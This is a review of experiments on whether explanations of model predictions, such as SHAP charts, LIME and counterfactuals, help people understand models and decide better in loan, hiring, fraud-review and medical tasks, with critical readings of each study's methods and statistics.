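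The fall in trust was the right response here, although some explanation tools aim to increase trust. Follow-up experiments with another 380 people tested what caused the fall by changing either the model or the chart. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the chart so that people noticed the bias less raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, even though the model was just as biased. A software supplier could therefore make a biased model look more trustworthy by redesigning the chart, and people would still understand the chart almost as well.

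The charts could reveal this bias because they showed sex as an input. A model without that input can still disadvantage women through related inputs, such as occupation or weekly hours, and even a manager who reads its charts perfectly might not notice the bias.

### Borderline cases

A loan officer's judgement matters most when the score is close to the cut-off, and SHAP plots may be hardest to read there. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested 46 people with data science experience, 22 on SHAP and 24 on LIME. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. In a trial run, people had answered from their knowledge of things like crime rates instead of from the chart, so the researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5.

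Participants studied three explained examples and then answered four questions about each of two new homes. The model was confident about one home (the clear case) and much less confident about the other (the borderline case), which lay nearer to the *decision boundary*, where the predicted class changes. The SHAP group's average score fell from 8.18 on the clear case to 5.55 on the borderline one. The LIME group's average was already low on the clear case, at 5.42, and did not change significantly. Everyone answered the borderline case second, so practice should have helped them on it. But the result comes from only one pair of homes, which may have differed in other ways.

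Participants could not tell which case they had got wrong. Of the 20 people asked to compare the two cases, 15 found the clear case harder, and none of those 15 answered the questions on the borderline case correctly. Jalali and colleagues attribute this to practice. One participant did not know how to work with the charts for the first home but found it clear for the second.

Jalali and colleagues also found a fault in the display. SHAP rescales each plot to fit the space available, so a home where every input had a small effect still got long bars. Participants compared the bars across plots and took the longer one for the stronger influence, even when its SHAP value was much smaller. Staff who work through dozens of plots in a row, such as fraud analysts, could easily make the same mistake, which a fixed scale would prevent.

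### Reading in what the explanation does not state

Most readers treat a SHAP plot as a guide to what would happen if an input changed. Collaris and colleagues asked participants how the predicted price would change if a certain input increased, and 91% answered that it would rise or fall, although the plot doesn't show this. Participants may have relied on common sense, for instance that more crime lowers house prices, and some may have been right about the model, but they believed they had learned the answer from the plot. A loan officer who takes the SHAP value for high debt as the effect of clearing the debt makes the same mistake.

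*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of over-reading directly. In the study, 200 people in the UK saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. About four in five knew little or nothing about machine learning. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it could settle and one that it could not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

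One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. Unlike a SHAP plot, it did not explain individual predictions or show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk. The other three were a map of how the prediction changed with two measurements, a counterfactual, and the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree. People judged the answerable statement correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model.

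Participants did much worse on statements whose truth they could not infer from the explanation. For example, many thought the bar chart showed that a higher body mass index would increase the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer" for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. Even if all of those answers were correct, they recognised the limits of an explanation less than half the time. They did best on these statements with the counterfactual, but the 39% they got correct was only slightly better than guessing.

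People who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who saw that it didn't support one. Managers therefore can't rely on staff to ask for help when they over-read a chart, because those staff may feel sure of their conclusion.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more people read into it. Their results fit this, since people shown the map or the bar chart scored highest on questions about what the explanation stated and lowest on questions about what it left out. But each explanation came with only one question of each type, so some of the difference may come from how the questions were worded. The finding that people miss the limits of explanations is firmer, because it held for all four explanations.

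### Whether counterfactuals are easier

Test results for counterfactuals are mixed, although supporters often argue that they suit the way people think because people naturally ask why one thing happened instead of another. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) lists five studies from 2022 and 2023 in which counterfactuals improved people's performance on a task, and three from 2021 and 2022 in which they did not, with one study on both lists. Ratings were more consistently favourable, as one would expect if counterfactuals mainly make people feel that they understand.

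In their own experiment, 236 people, divided into four groups, estimated house prices with the help of a model. The first group got no explanation, and the second got feature importance scores. The third got *point counterfactuals*, which give one alternative value, for example that the model would have predicted a higher price if the house had 120 square metres. The fourth got *interval counterfactuals*, which give a range, such as 115 to 130 square metres.

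In the first part, participants saw the details of a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group with no explanation. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues describe the interval result as clear superiority. On the scale of their statistical analysis, the estimated reductions in error were 0.164 for intervals, 0.123 for points and 0.097 for importance scores. Points narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079), so the results are weak evidence that intervals are better than points.

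The first part may not measure understanding either. People could improve their estimates by moving them closer to the model's prediction, even without understanding it, and the interval group was more willing to leave later decisions to the model. The second part was a better test because participants saw new houses without the model's prediction or an explanation, and guessed both the true price and what the model would predict. None of the explanations made a significant difference. Interval counterfactuals are a promising format that may help people use a prediction, but there is no sign yet that they teach people how the model works.

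### How 410 HR managers read a hiring dashboard

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who may have little interest in topics such as Boston house prices. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), Kalff and Simbeck tested 410 HR managers in Germany on a recruitment dashboard copied from a real product. The dashboard ranked job applicants and gave each a grade and a skill match. The top applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than some lower-ranked applicants, and nothing on the screen explained why.

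The managers first rated their own AI literacy on 15 statements, such as "I can explain how machine learning works at a general level". Kalff and Simbeck divided the scale into three equal parts, which put 91 managers in the low group, 185 in the medium group and 134 in the high group. Everyone then looked at the plain dashboard. After that, each manager saw one of three versions with an explanation, which the researchers assigned at random:

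- *Important features* named the inputs that had influenced the result, without showing how strongly.
- *Counterfactuals*, under the heading "What if?", showed what would have led to a different result.
- *Model criteria* described what the model generally considers when it ranks applicants.

For both dashboards, managers judged five factual statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills". They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so guessing would average 1.67 correct answers. They also rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard was, and whether they could act on it.

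The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, first with the plain dashboard and then with the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
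| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

Model criteria lowered the scores of all three groups, and counterfactuals lowered those of the low-literacy group. Scores improved significantly only when managers with high AI literacy were shown important features. All three explanations raised the managers' average rating of the dashboard, though the gains were significant only for those with medium or high AI literacy. Model criteria raised the average rating from 2.85 to 3.11 while making the managers' answers worse, so an employer that chose an explanation from a satisfaction survey could have picked the most harmful one.

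Nearly a third of the large gain in the high-literacy group may be due to its low starting score. That score, 1.98, was the lowest in the table and close to what guessing would give. The other two high-literacy groups saw the same plain dashboard and scored 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing and suggest that something may have distorted this group. A group that scores unusually low partly by chance will tend to do better the second time, whatever it sees. If this group had started at the average of the other two, about 2.39, it would have gained 0.96 instead of 1.37. The explanation probably still helped these managers, since 0.96 is a sizeable gain and their final score of 3.35 is the highest in the table.

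Another problem is that everyone saw the plain dashboard first and no group saw it twice, so practice may have raised the second scores or boredom may have lowered them. The scores of all three low-literacy groups fell, including the one that saw important features. Some of the 0.57-point fall with counterfactuals may therefore have come from answering a second round of questions. That fall is also based on only about 30 managers, and its uncorrected p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing nine combinations. The comparison between explanations is safer, because every group saw the dashboards in the same order. At every level of literacy, the scores of managers who saw important features either rose or fell least.

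The study measured how well managers read a dashboard but did not measure whom they would have hired. The dashboard also identified important features without showing how large their effects were, so the result may not apply to SHAP plots, which do.

### What self-rated literacy says about training

The table shows that managers with more AI literacy gained the most from important features. Kalff and Simbeck recommend job-specific training, but a course might not produce the same benefit. The study did not assign managers to a level of literacy, and those who rated themselves highly may have been younger, more interested in technology or more used to dashboards. Any of these could explain why they benefited, and a course would not change a manager's age or interests.

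The literacy scale also measures what people believe they can do. On the plain dashboard, managers with high self-rated literacy scored lower than those with low self-rated literacy in all three randomly assigned groups, possibly because people who feel confident about AI are less willing to answer "you can't tell". Collaris and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale with SHAP plots. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, self-rated knowledge of machine learning did not predict comprehension. A course that made staff more confident could therefore raise their literacy scores without improving their reading, and could even make their reading worse.

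Other characteristics are no better as a guide to what to teach. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with more education did better on questions about what the explanations stated and about what they left out. Yet people who scored higher on a short test of graph reading did slightly worse on questions about what the explanations stated. Neither result shows what a lesson on graphs would achieve. To find out, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group of staff and compare their answers with those of untrained staff.

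### Reason codes

None of these experiments tested reason codes, so they cannot show whether applicants or staff understand the phrases in a refusal letter. The closest evidence comes from the HR managers who saw important features, because that display, like reason codes, named inputs without their sizes. The display made no significant difference to managers with low or medium AI literacy. However, these managers were judging a ranked list of other people, while an applicant reads a letter about their own finances.

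A useful test of reason codes would cover what the phrases leave out as well as what they state. Readers might have to judge whether "length of residence" means the applicant had moved too recently, whether the first reason on the list counted most, and whether fixing one of the listed problems would have led to approval. The invented lender's letter does not answer the last question, and the results for charts and counterfactuals suggest that many readers would not notice the omission.

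## Online experiments: what explanations do to decisions

Researchers also measure decisions directly, because comprehension tests cannot show whether people decide better when they see an explanation. In a typical online experiment, participants judge cases with known answers, such as old loan applications. All participants get a model's advice, but only some also see an explanation. Most participants have no experience of the task, and their only training in reading the explanation is a short introduction.

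### Counting helpful and harmful changes

In the most informative design, participants decide alone, then see the advice, with or without an explanation, and decide again. For a yes/no decision, this tests the advice's influence only when the advice contradicts the first answer. There are then four possible results, because the advice may be right or wrong and the participant may follow it or not.

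| First decision | Advice | Second decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | follows the advice | helpful change |
| wrong | right | stays the same | missed correction |
| right | wrong | follows the advice | harmful change |
| right | wrong | stays the same | error avoided |

Suppose a loan officer decides 70 of 100 applications correctly without help. After seeing a model's advice, the officer corrects 12 wrong decisions but changes 5 correct ones to wrong, ending with 77 correct. If adding an explanation raises those numbers to 15 and 8, the officer follows the model more often but still ends with 77 correct. Experiments that report only how often people followed the advice would not show that the explanation left accuracy unchanged.

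Some experiments show participants the advice without first asking them to decide alone. This is closer to the many jobs in which staff see the score from the start, but when a participant agrees with wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether the advice misled the participant or whether they would have made the same mistake without it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer by showing the answer first. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. They became more confident, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

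### Judging car prices with a model that was right half the time

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted helpful and harmful changes among 200 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Every participant got a model's advice, and 102 also saw a chart of SHAP values. Nobody found out during the experiment whether their answers were right.

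The model had been 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its input data to cause errors and set its accuracy in the experiment at 50%. This was no better than chance, so people could not gain on average just by following the advice more often. Over the 12 cars, participants made an average of 0.6 helpful changes and 1.0 harmful ones, so the advice lowered their scores by about 0.4 correct answers on average.

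The explanations themselves made little measurable difference. The reported correlations imply that people who saw them made, on average, about 0.29 more harmful changes and 0.08 more helpful ones than people who did not. With 200 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The main findings concern how participants saw the model, which they rated after the last car on its transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome. People who had seen explanations rated the model as more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then used *mediation analysis* to divide the link between perceived transparency and harmful changes into a direct part and parts that run through intermediate factors. A positive number in the table means more harmful changes.

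| Route from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| direct | | −0.255 |
| through trust in the model's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| through responsibility given to the model | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| total | | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the model equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted less wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both of these went with adopting more wrong advice. Together, these two links outweighed the first, so overall, people who found the model more transparent tended to adopt more wrong advice.

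The total link with helpful changes was almost the same size, at +0.174. So people who found the model transparent followed it more often whether it was right or wrong, and they were not clearly better at telling when it was right.

### What the mediation analysis cannot prove

The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not people's levels of perceived transparency, trust or responsibility, so other differences between people could explain the links. For example, someone who generally likes technology might give the model high ratings on all three and also follow its advice.

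Another problem is that participants gave their ratings after making their decisions. One statement on the responsibility scale was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation". Someone who had just switched to the model's answer on several cars would be right to agree. The scale may therefore partly measure how much people had followed the model, rather than a belief that made them follow it.

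The protective link is also fragile, because it appears only when the analysis holds trust and responsibility constant. Without that adjustment, people who found the model more transparent made slightly more harmful changes (a correlation of 0.139). Few people rated the model as transparent but incompetent, or the reverse, so the data contain little information about the effect of transparency on its own. A second statistical model gave the same pattern, but it used the same answers and so has the same limitation.

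A better test of the responsibility explanation would vary responsibility directly, for instance by telling a random half of participants that they would have to justify their decisions. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that mistakes had little consequence for participants, and that setting the model's accuracy at 50% may have made its errors more noticeable and so lowered people's trust in it.

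### Loan applications and job candidates

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people approved or refused loan applications. One group had no advice, and one saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: a SHAP chart, three counterfactuals, three similar applications or an if-then rule. The five groups that received advice did not make an initial decision before seeing it. Participants practised on eight applications and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another eight without feedback and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

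In Cau and Spano's experiment, SHAP charts did not significantly improve accuracy. The p-value was 0.035, but they had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals came closer to that threshold, with a p-value of 0.015, although people rated them harder to understand than the SHAP charts.

A follow-up analysis suggests that counterfactuals may have helped people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. On the scale of the statistical model, counterfactuals raised accuracy by 0.87 when the advice was wrong. This gain was 0.84 smaller when the advice was right, which left almost no effect. Cau and Spano emphasise that counterfactuals made people more willing to follow correct advice, but their accuracy estimates better fit the idea that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong advice. They had not planned this analysis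 in advance, so a new experiment needs to confirm the result.

The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. The table shows how often people followed the advice, averaged over the applications of each kind and everyone who saw advice.

| The advice was | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| right | 88% | 57% |
| wrong | 79% | 72% |

When the model was confident, most people followed it even when it was wrong. They got about 52% of the applications right, while copying the model every time would have given 62.5%. These figures don't estimate how often bank staff would be misled, because Cau and Spano deliberately included many model errors and the 72% comes from a single application.

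In a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 146 people in the loan experiment with data from 96 people who had screened job candidates. They compared SHAP-style explanations of a single case with "model-centric" explanations, such as summaries of the model's general behavior. When the advice was right, the odds of a correct decision were 46% higher with the single-case explanation. Everyone saw an explanation, so this doesn't show that either kind was better than advice alone. The comparison also wasn't strictly between single-case and general explanations, because the loan group's "model-centric" explanation was a rule for the application on the screen.

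When the advice was wrong and low-confidence, the effect of explanations depended on *need for cognition*, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard. Explanations of the individual case made people with a low score less likely to copy the wrong advice, and people with a high score more likely to. The result rests on only 133 decisions and narrowly passes the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.041), which is too little evidence for an employer to choose displays by personality.

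### Whether explanations add anything to the advice

In an early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people make decisions with advice from a model that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Not all later papers describe the result this way. Cau and Spano's loan paper lists it among studies in which explanations may have raised accuracy compared with either advice alone or no help. These are very different comparisons, because explained advice can easily beat no help even when the explanation contributes nothing.

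Newer experiments have replaced charts with explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), these explanations made people follow the predictions more often but did not improve their average accuracy. The increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. People who saw only the prediction were already fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

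*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Adding written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another, with no measurable fall in how often people corrected the model's errors. The gain is small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.00, which would mean no effect, to 1.33.

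Meta-analyses combine many such experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Both express results in standard deviations, so they can combine tasks scored on different scales.

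| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Role of explanations | no significant difference | larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002) |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and the researchers suggested that the field give them less attention. Explanations could still help in some cases, since the results varied widely. The researchers thought explanations might work with some types of AI and not others, but they had too few studies to check. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites another meta-analysis, by Schemmer and colleagues in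 2022, as showing that feature-based and rule-based explanations often help no more than predictions alone.

The 2026 result is more encouraging but provides little evidence about SHAP plots. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, the kind that usually produce credit scores. The finding is also exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed in many ways from those without. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples.

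People may decide more accurately with explained AI advice than they do alone, but this doesn't show that they got better at spotting the AI's errors. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will usually raise accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. To show that explanations help people judge the advice, an experiment has to report people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice.

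Most experiments also give participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the few that told people whether their decisions had been right, people working with AI tended to do better than people or AI alone, especially when they also saw explanations. These studies are too few to show that feedback and training work, but they are a reason to test both.

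### Why understanding the model may not reveal its errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a theoretical reason for these weak results. They distinguish between understanding the right answer, the answer the model would give, and whether the model is wrong. Tools such as SHAP calculate an explanation from the model alone, so it can help people understand what the model would answer. But once people can see the prediction, the explanation adds no information about the right answer.

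Chen and colleagues prove that people without knowledge of the task cannot use an explanation of this kind to identify the right answer or the model's errors any better than they could from the prediction alone. They illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles by topic but knows no human language. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates that word with sport. It still can't tell whether the article is about sport, so it does best to accept every prediction. The proof assumes that the prediction already makes the best use of the information the model has.

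People with relevant knowledge can do better. Chen and colleagues describe how such people can check whether the model should use an input and whether that input pushes the prediction in a sensible direction. A loan officer might object to a model that uses an applicant's first name or treats a higher income as a sign of risk. Staff may also know that a recorded input is wrong.

That knowledge can also mislead them. In a model that detects fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was an important clue, because the hotels in the data were all in Chicago and people who invent a review are less likely to mention specific places. Someone who read the explanation correctly but rejected the prediction because "Chicago" seemed irrelevant could have overridden good advice.

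How well people know a task can affect whether they do better with a model's help than the model does alone. In an experiment described by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, people got the same kind of advice on two tasks, from models that were 73% accurate. On fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the model, which was still below the model's own score. On bird photographs, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the model, which was better than either people or the model alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model.

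Chen and colleagues also ran experiments that controlled how much participants could use their own knowledge. People agreed with the model more often when they could not use that knowledge, and also when the explanation matched what they already believed. The second result is a concern for staff training, because an explanation can match someone's beliefs even when the prediction is wrong. The researchers note that these experiments support the theory but do not directly test the theorems.

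### Two errors at the invented lender

For example, the model gives a 60% risk to the applicant with high debt and a missed payment. High debt makes the largest contribution in the SHAP plot, at 17.5 points. The loan officer has a letter confirming that the applicant repaid the debt last week, but the lender's records are a month old. If the officer reads the plot correctly, she notices the error, because she knows that the fact behind the largest contribution is out of date. She corrects the record and reruns the model. The risk falls to 20%, and the lender approves the loan.

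Reading skill matters here because an officer who mistook the 17.5 points for the effect of clearing the debt would wrongly uphold the refusal. The plot is more useful when a model has 40 inputs instead of two, since the officer could not check all 40 and needs to know which ones mattered.

Suppose an applicant with low debt and no missed payments has just lost their job. The model has no input for employment, so it predicts a 10% risk and recommends approval. The SHAP plot starts at 30% and subtracts 12.5 points for the low debt and 7.5 for the clean payment record. Both inputs are correct and relevant, and it makes sense that they lower the predicted risk. An officer who reads the plot correctly but does not know about the job loss will find nothing wrong with it and may feel more confident in a bad decision.

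An officer who knows about the job loss can reject the advice without the plot. At most, a complete plot confirms that the model has not taken employment into account, which a plain list of inputs would also show. A course on reading SHAP plots could therefore help with the first error but would do almost nothing for the second. A better way to catch the second would be for officers to ask every applicant about recent changes in their work.

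### When an explanation makes the advice easy to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that people don't need to understand the model if the explanation lets them check its advice quickly. Solving a maze takes time, but if the computer draws a route, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A model that reads contracts can highlight the clause behind its answer, so a manager can check that clause without reading the whole contract. A fraud analyst might be able to check a flagged payment with one phone call.

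Experiments disagree partly because explanations differ in how much they tell people beyond what they could easily see for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments. In one, people had to detect deceptive text, and all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they offered almost no useful information that people lacked. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they missed.

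Chen and colleagues' theorem does not rule out the gains on deceptive text, although they give fake reviews as an example of a task in which people lack useful knowledge. The theorem covers only people with no relevant knowledge at all, and anyone who reads English knows something about how people write.

A SHAP plot of a loan application makes only part of the advice easy to check. The loan officer can confirm the applicant's debt with a phone call or a bank statement, but nobody can confirm the 60% risk of default when the decision is due. The applicant would repay or default over the following years, and a lender that refuses the loan will never learn which would have happened.

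## Studies of professionals doing their own work

Professionals have task knowledge that most people in online experiments lack, but they may need explanations less because they already know which facts to check. They also work under different conditions. A fraud analyst has a queue to clear, sees far more honest customers than fraudsters, and can make some mistakes that cost far more than others. An experiment that leaves out these conditions can make a useless display look helpful or hide the benefit of a useful one.

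As in online experiments, researchers can attribute a benefit to an explanation when it came from the model's score. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. Comparing only the first and last figures gives a gain of 6 percentage points, but the explanation added only 0.8, which was not statistically significant.

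Some well-known studies only compared having both a model's prediction and its explanation with having neither. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, cite a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and colleagues as an example. Five anaesthesiologists were better at predicting dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model's prediction and its SHAP values than when they had neither. The experiment did not measure what the SHAP values added, because the anaesthesiologists never saw the prediction alone.

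*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) recommends that experts decide alone, see the model's prediction, reconsider, and only then see the explanation. It also recommends limiting their time, because experts with unlimited time may do as well alone as with the model.

### Three fraud analysts, half the orders fraudulent

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts show how much the design matters. The analysts reviewed card payments for a large online retailer, whose model gives each order a risk score. The retailer automatically approves orders with low scores and rejects those with high ones, so the analysts see only the orders in between, where the model is least certain.

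In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts judged 200 orders from the data alone and another 200 with the score as well. They then judged 300 orders with each of three feature attribution methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) and TreeInterpreter (another method for such models). Each explanation listed the six inputs that had contributed most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. Half of the orders were fraudulent.

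| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| data, score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |

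The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. The explanations appeared to restore much of the lost accuracy, but none differed significantly from the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the gain in accuracy as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues' published results don't support that.

The ranking also depends on the unrealistic share of fraud. About 15% of the orders this retailer's analysts actually review are fraudulent. At that rate, if the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of legitimate orders, their accuracy would have been 77.0% with data only (0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3) and 79.5% with TreeSHAP, which would have put TreeSHAP above data only instead of below it.

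### Counting lost revenue

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the real fraud rate of 15% and 500 orders in each condition, none of which the analysts had seen before. As in their normal work, the analysts could now pass a suspicious order to a senior colleague instead of approving or declining it. The researchers replaced accuracy as the main measure with *percent dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

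They set the costs from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts:

- A legitimate order is worth four times its price, because the customer is expected to spend another three times that amount later.
- Blocking a legitimate order loses 0.8 times its price. The retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later spending (0.5 + 0.1 × 3).
- Approving a fraudulent order loses three times its price, which covers the goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.
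- Blocking a fraudulent order loses nothing.

With these values, the measure is:

percent dollar regret = (0.8 × B + 3 × F) / (4 × L)

B is the total price of the legitimate orders the analysts blocked, F is the total price of the fraudulent orders they approved, and L is the total price of all legitimate orders.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 orders of $100 each, 3 of them fraudulent. The possible revenue is 4 × $1,700 = $6,800. If the analyst blocks one legitimate order and approves one fraudulent one, the retailer loses $80 + $300 = $380, or 5.6%. Both mistakes lower accuracy equally, although approving the fraudulent order costs nearly four times as much. An analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate and lose 13.2% of the possible revenue.

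### What the explanations added

| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Mean time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
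| random explanations | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, whereas in 2021 it had made them less accurate. It did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate customers but caught hardly any more fraud.

Adding TreeSHAP to the score raised the mean time per order from 51.3 to 67.3 seconds (p = 0.01). For 1,000 orders, that is about 19 hours of staff time instead of 14. None of the explanations significantly changed lost revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone.

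LIME had the highest accuracy, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it, even though it had the largest financial loss. With LIME, the analysts declined few legitimate orders, which raised their accuracy, but they caught less fraud than with the score alone. That difference is only about eight of roughly 75 fraudulent orders, so it could easily be due to chance.

The published mean times appear to include ten minutes that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for every order an analyst passed to a senior colleague. If so, about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from passing on fewer orders. Without the added minutes, the analysts took about 38 seconds with the score and 48 with TreeSHAP, so the explanation still slowed them down, by 10 seconds instead of 16.

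### Random and irrelevant explanations

The experiment also tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. In one condition, the analysts saw randomly chosen inputs instead of those that had influenced the score. In another, they saw placebo explanations made of facts unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an internet address, each randomly marked as raising or lowering the risk.

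The analysts lost about as much revenue with these senseless explanations as with the genuine ones. They did notice the difference, and rated the information much worse than in any other condition, including the one with only the order data.

Genuine explanations also made the analysts feel more confident. They said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP and 36% with LIME, which was the display with the largest loss.

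Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, since they were faster with random ones near the end of the experiment than with TreeSHAP near the beginning. But the ten-minute additions can account for that difference, because without them the analysts took about 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with random explanations.

### How far the fraud results go

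The study included only three analysts, although they were the retailer's whole team. The researchers randomly assigned orders to conditions, but the analysts went through the conditions in a fixed sequence: data first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice may therefore explain some of the improvement with the score. The random and irrelevant explanations came last, so practice may also have hidden some of the harm they did.

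Lost revenue did not differ significantly, but there may still have been a real difference. The gap between 8.9% with the score and 9.7% with TreeSHAP would be worth $80,000 on $10 million of possible revenue. Amarasinghe and colleagues still found no significant differences when they varied the assumed costs, so the result depends less on their choice of costs, but this doesn't make up for the small sample.

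The analysts also had no training period with the explanations and no feedback on their decisions, although in their normal work they regularly learn which orders they got wrong. In interviews afterwards, one said they stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another carefully checked each one and expected to get faster as their trust grew. The analysts wanted to see how reliable the explanations had been on past orders, and to check the listed facts without scrolling through the whole file. The experiment tested explanations as the retailer might first install them, so it can't show what trained analysts would do with them after six months.

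### The Rabobank study

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested SHAP on a similar task with many more people. The participants were students working with public data, not bank staff, though one of the researchers worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank. They decided whether the model's alerts were correct, much as an analyst does with flagged payments.

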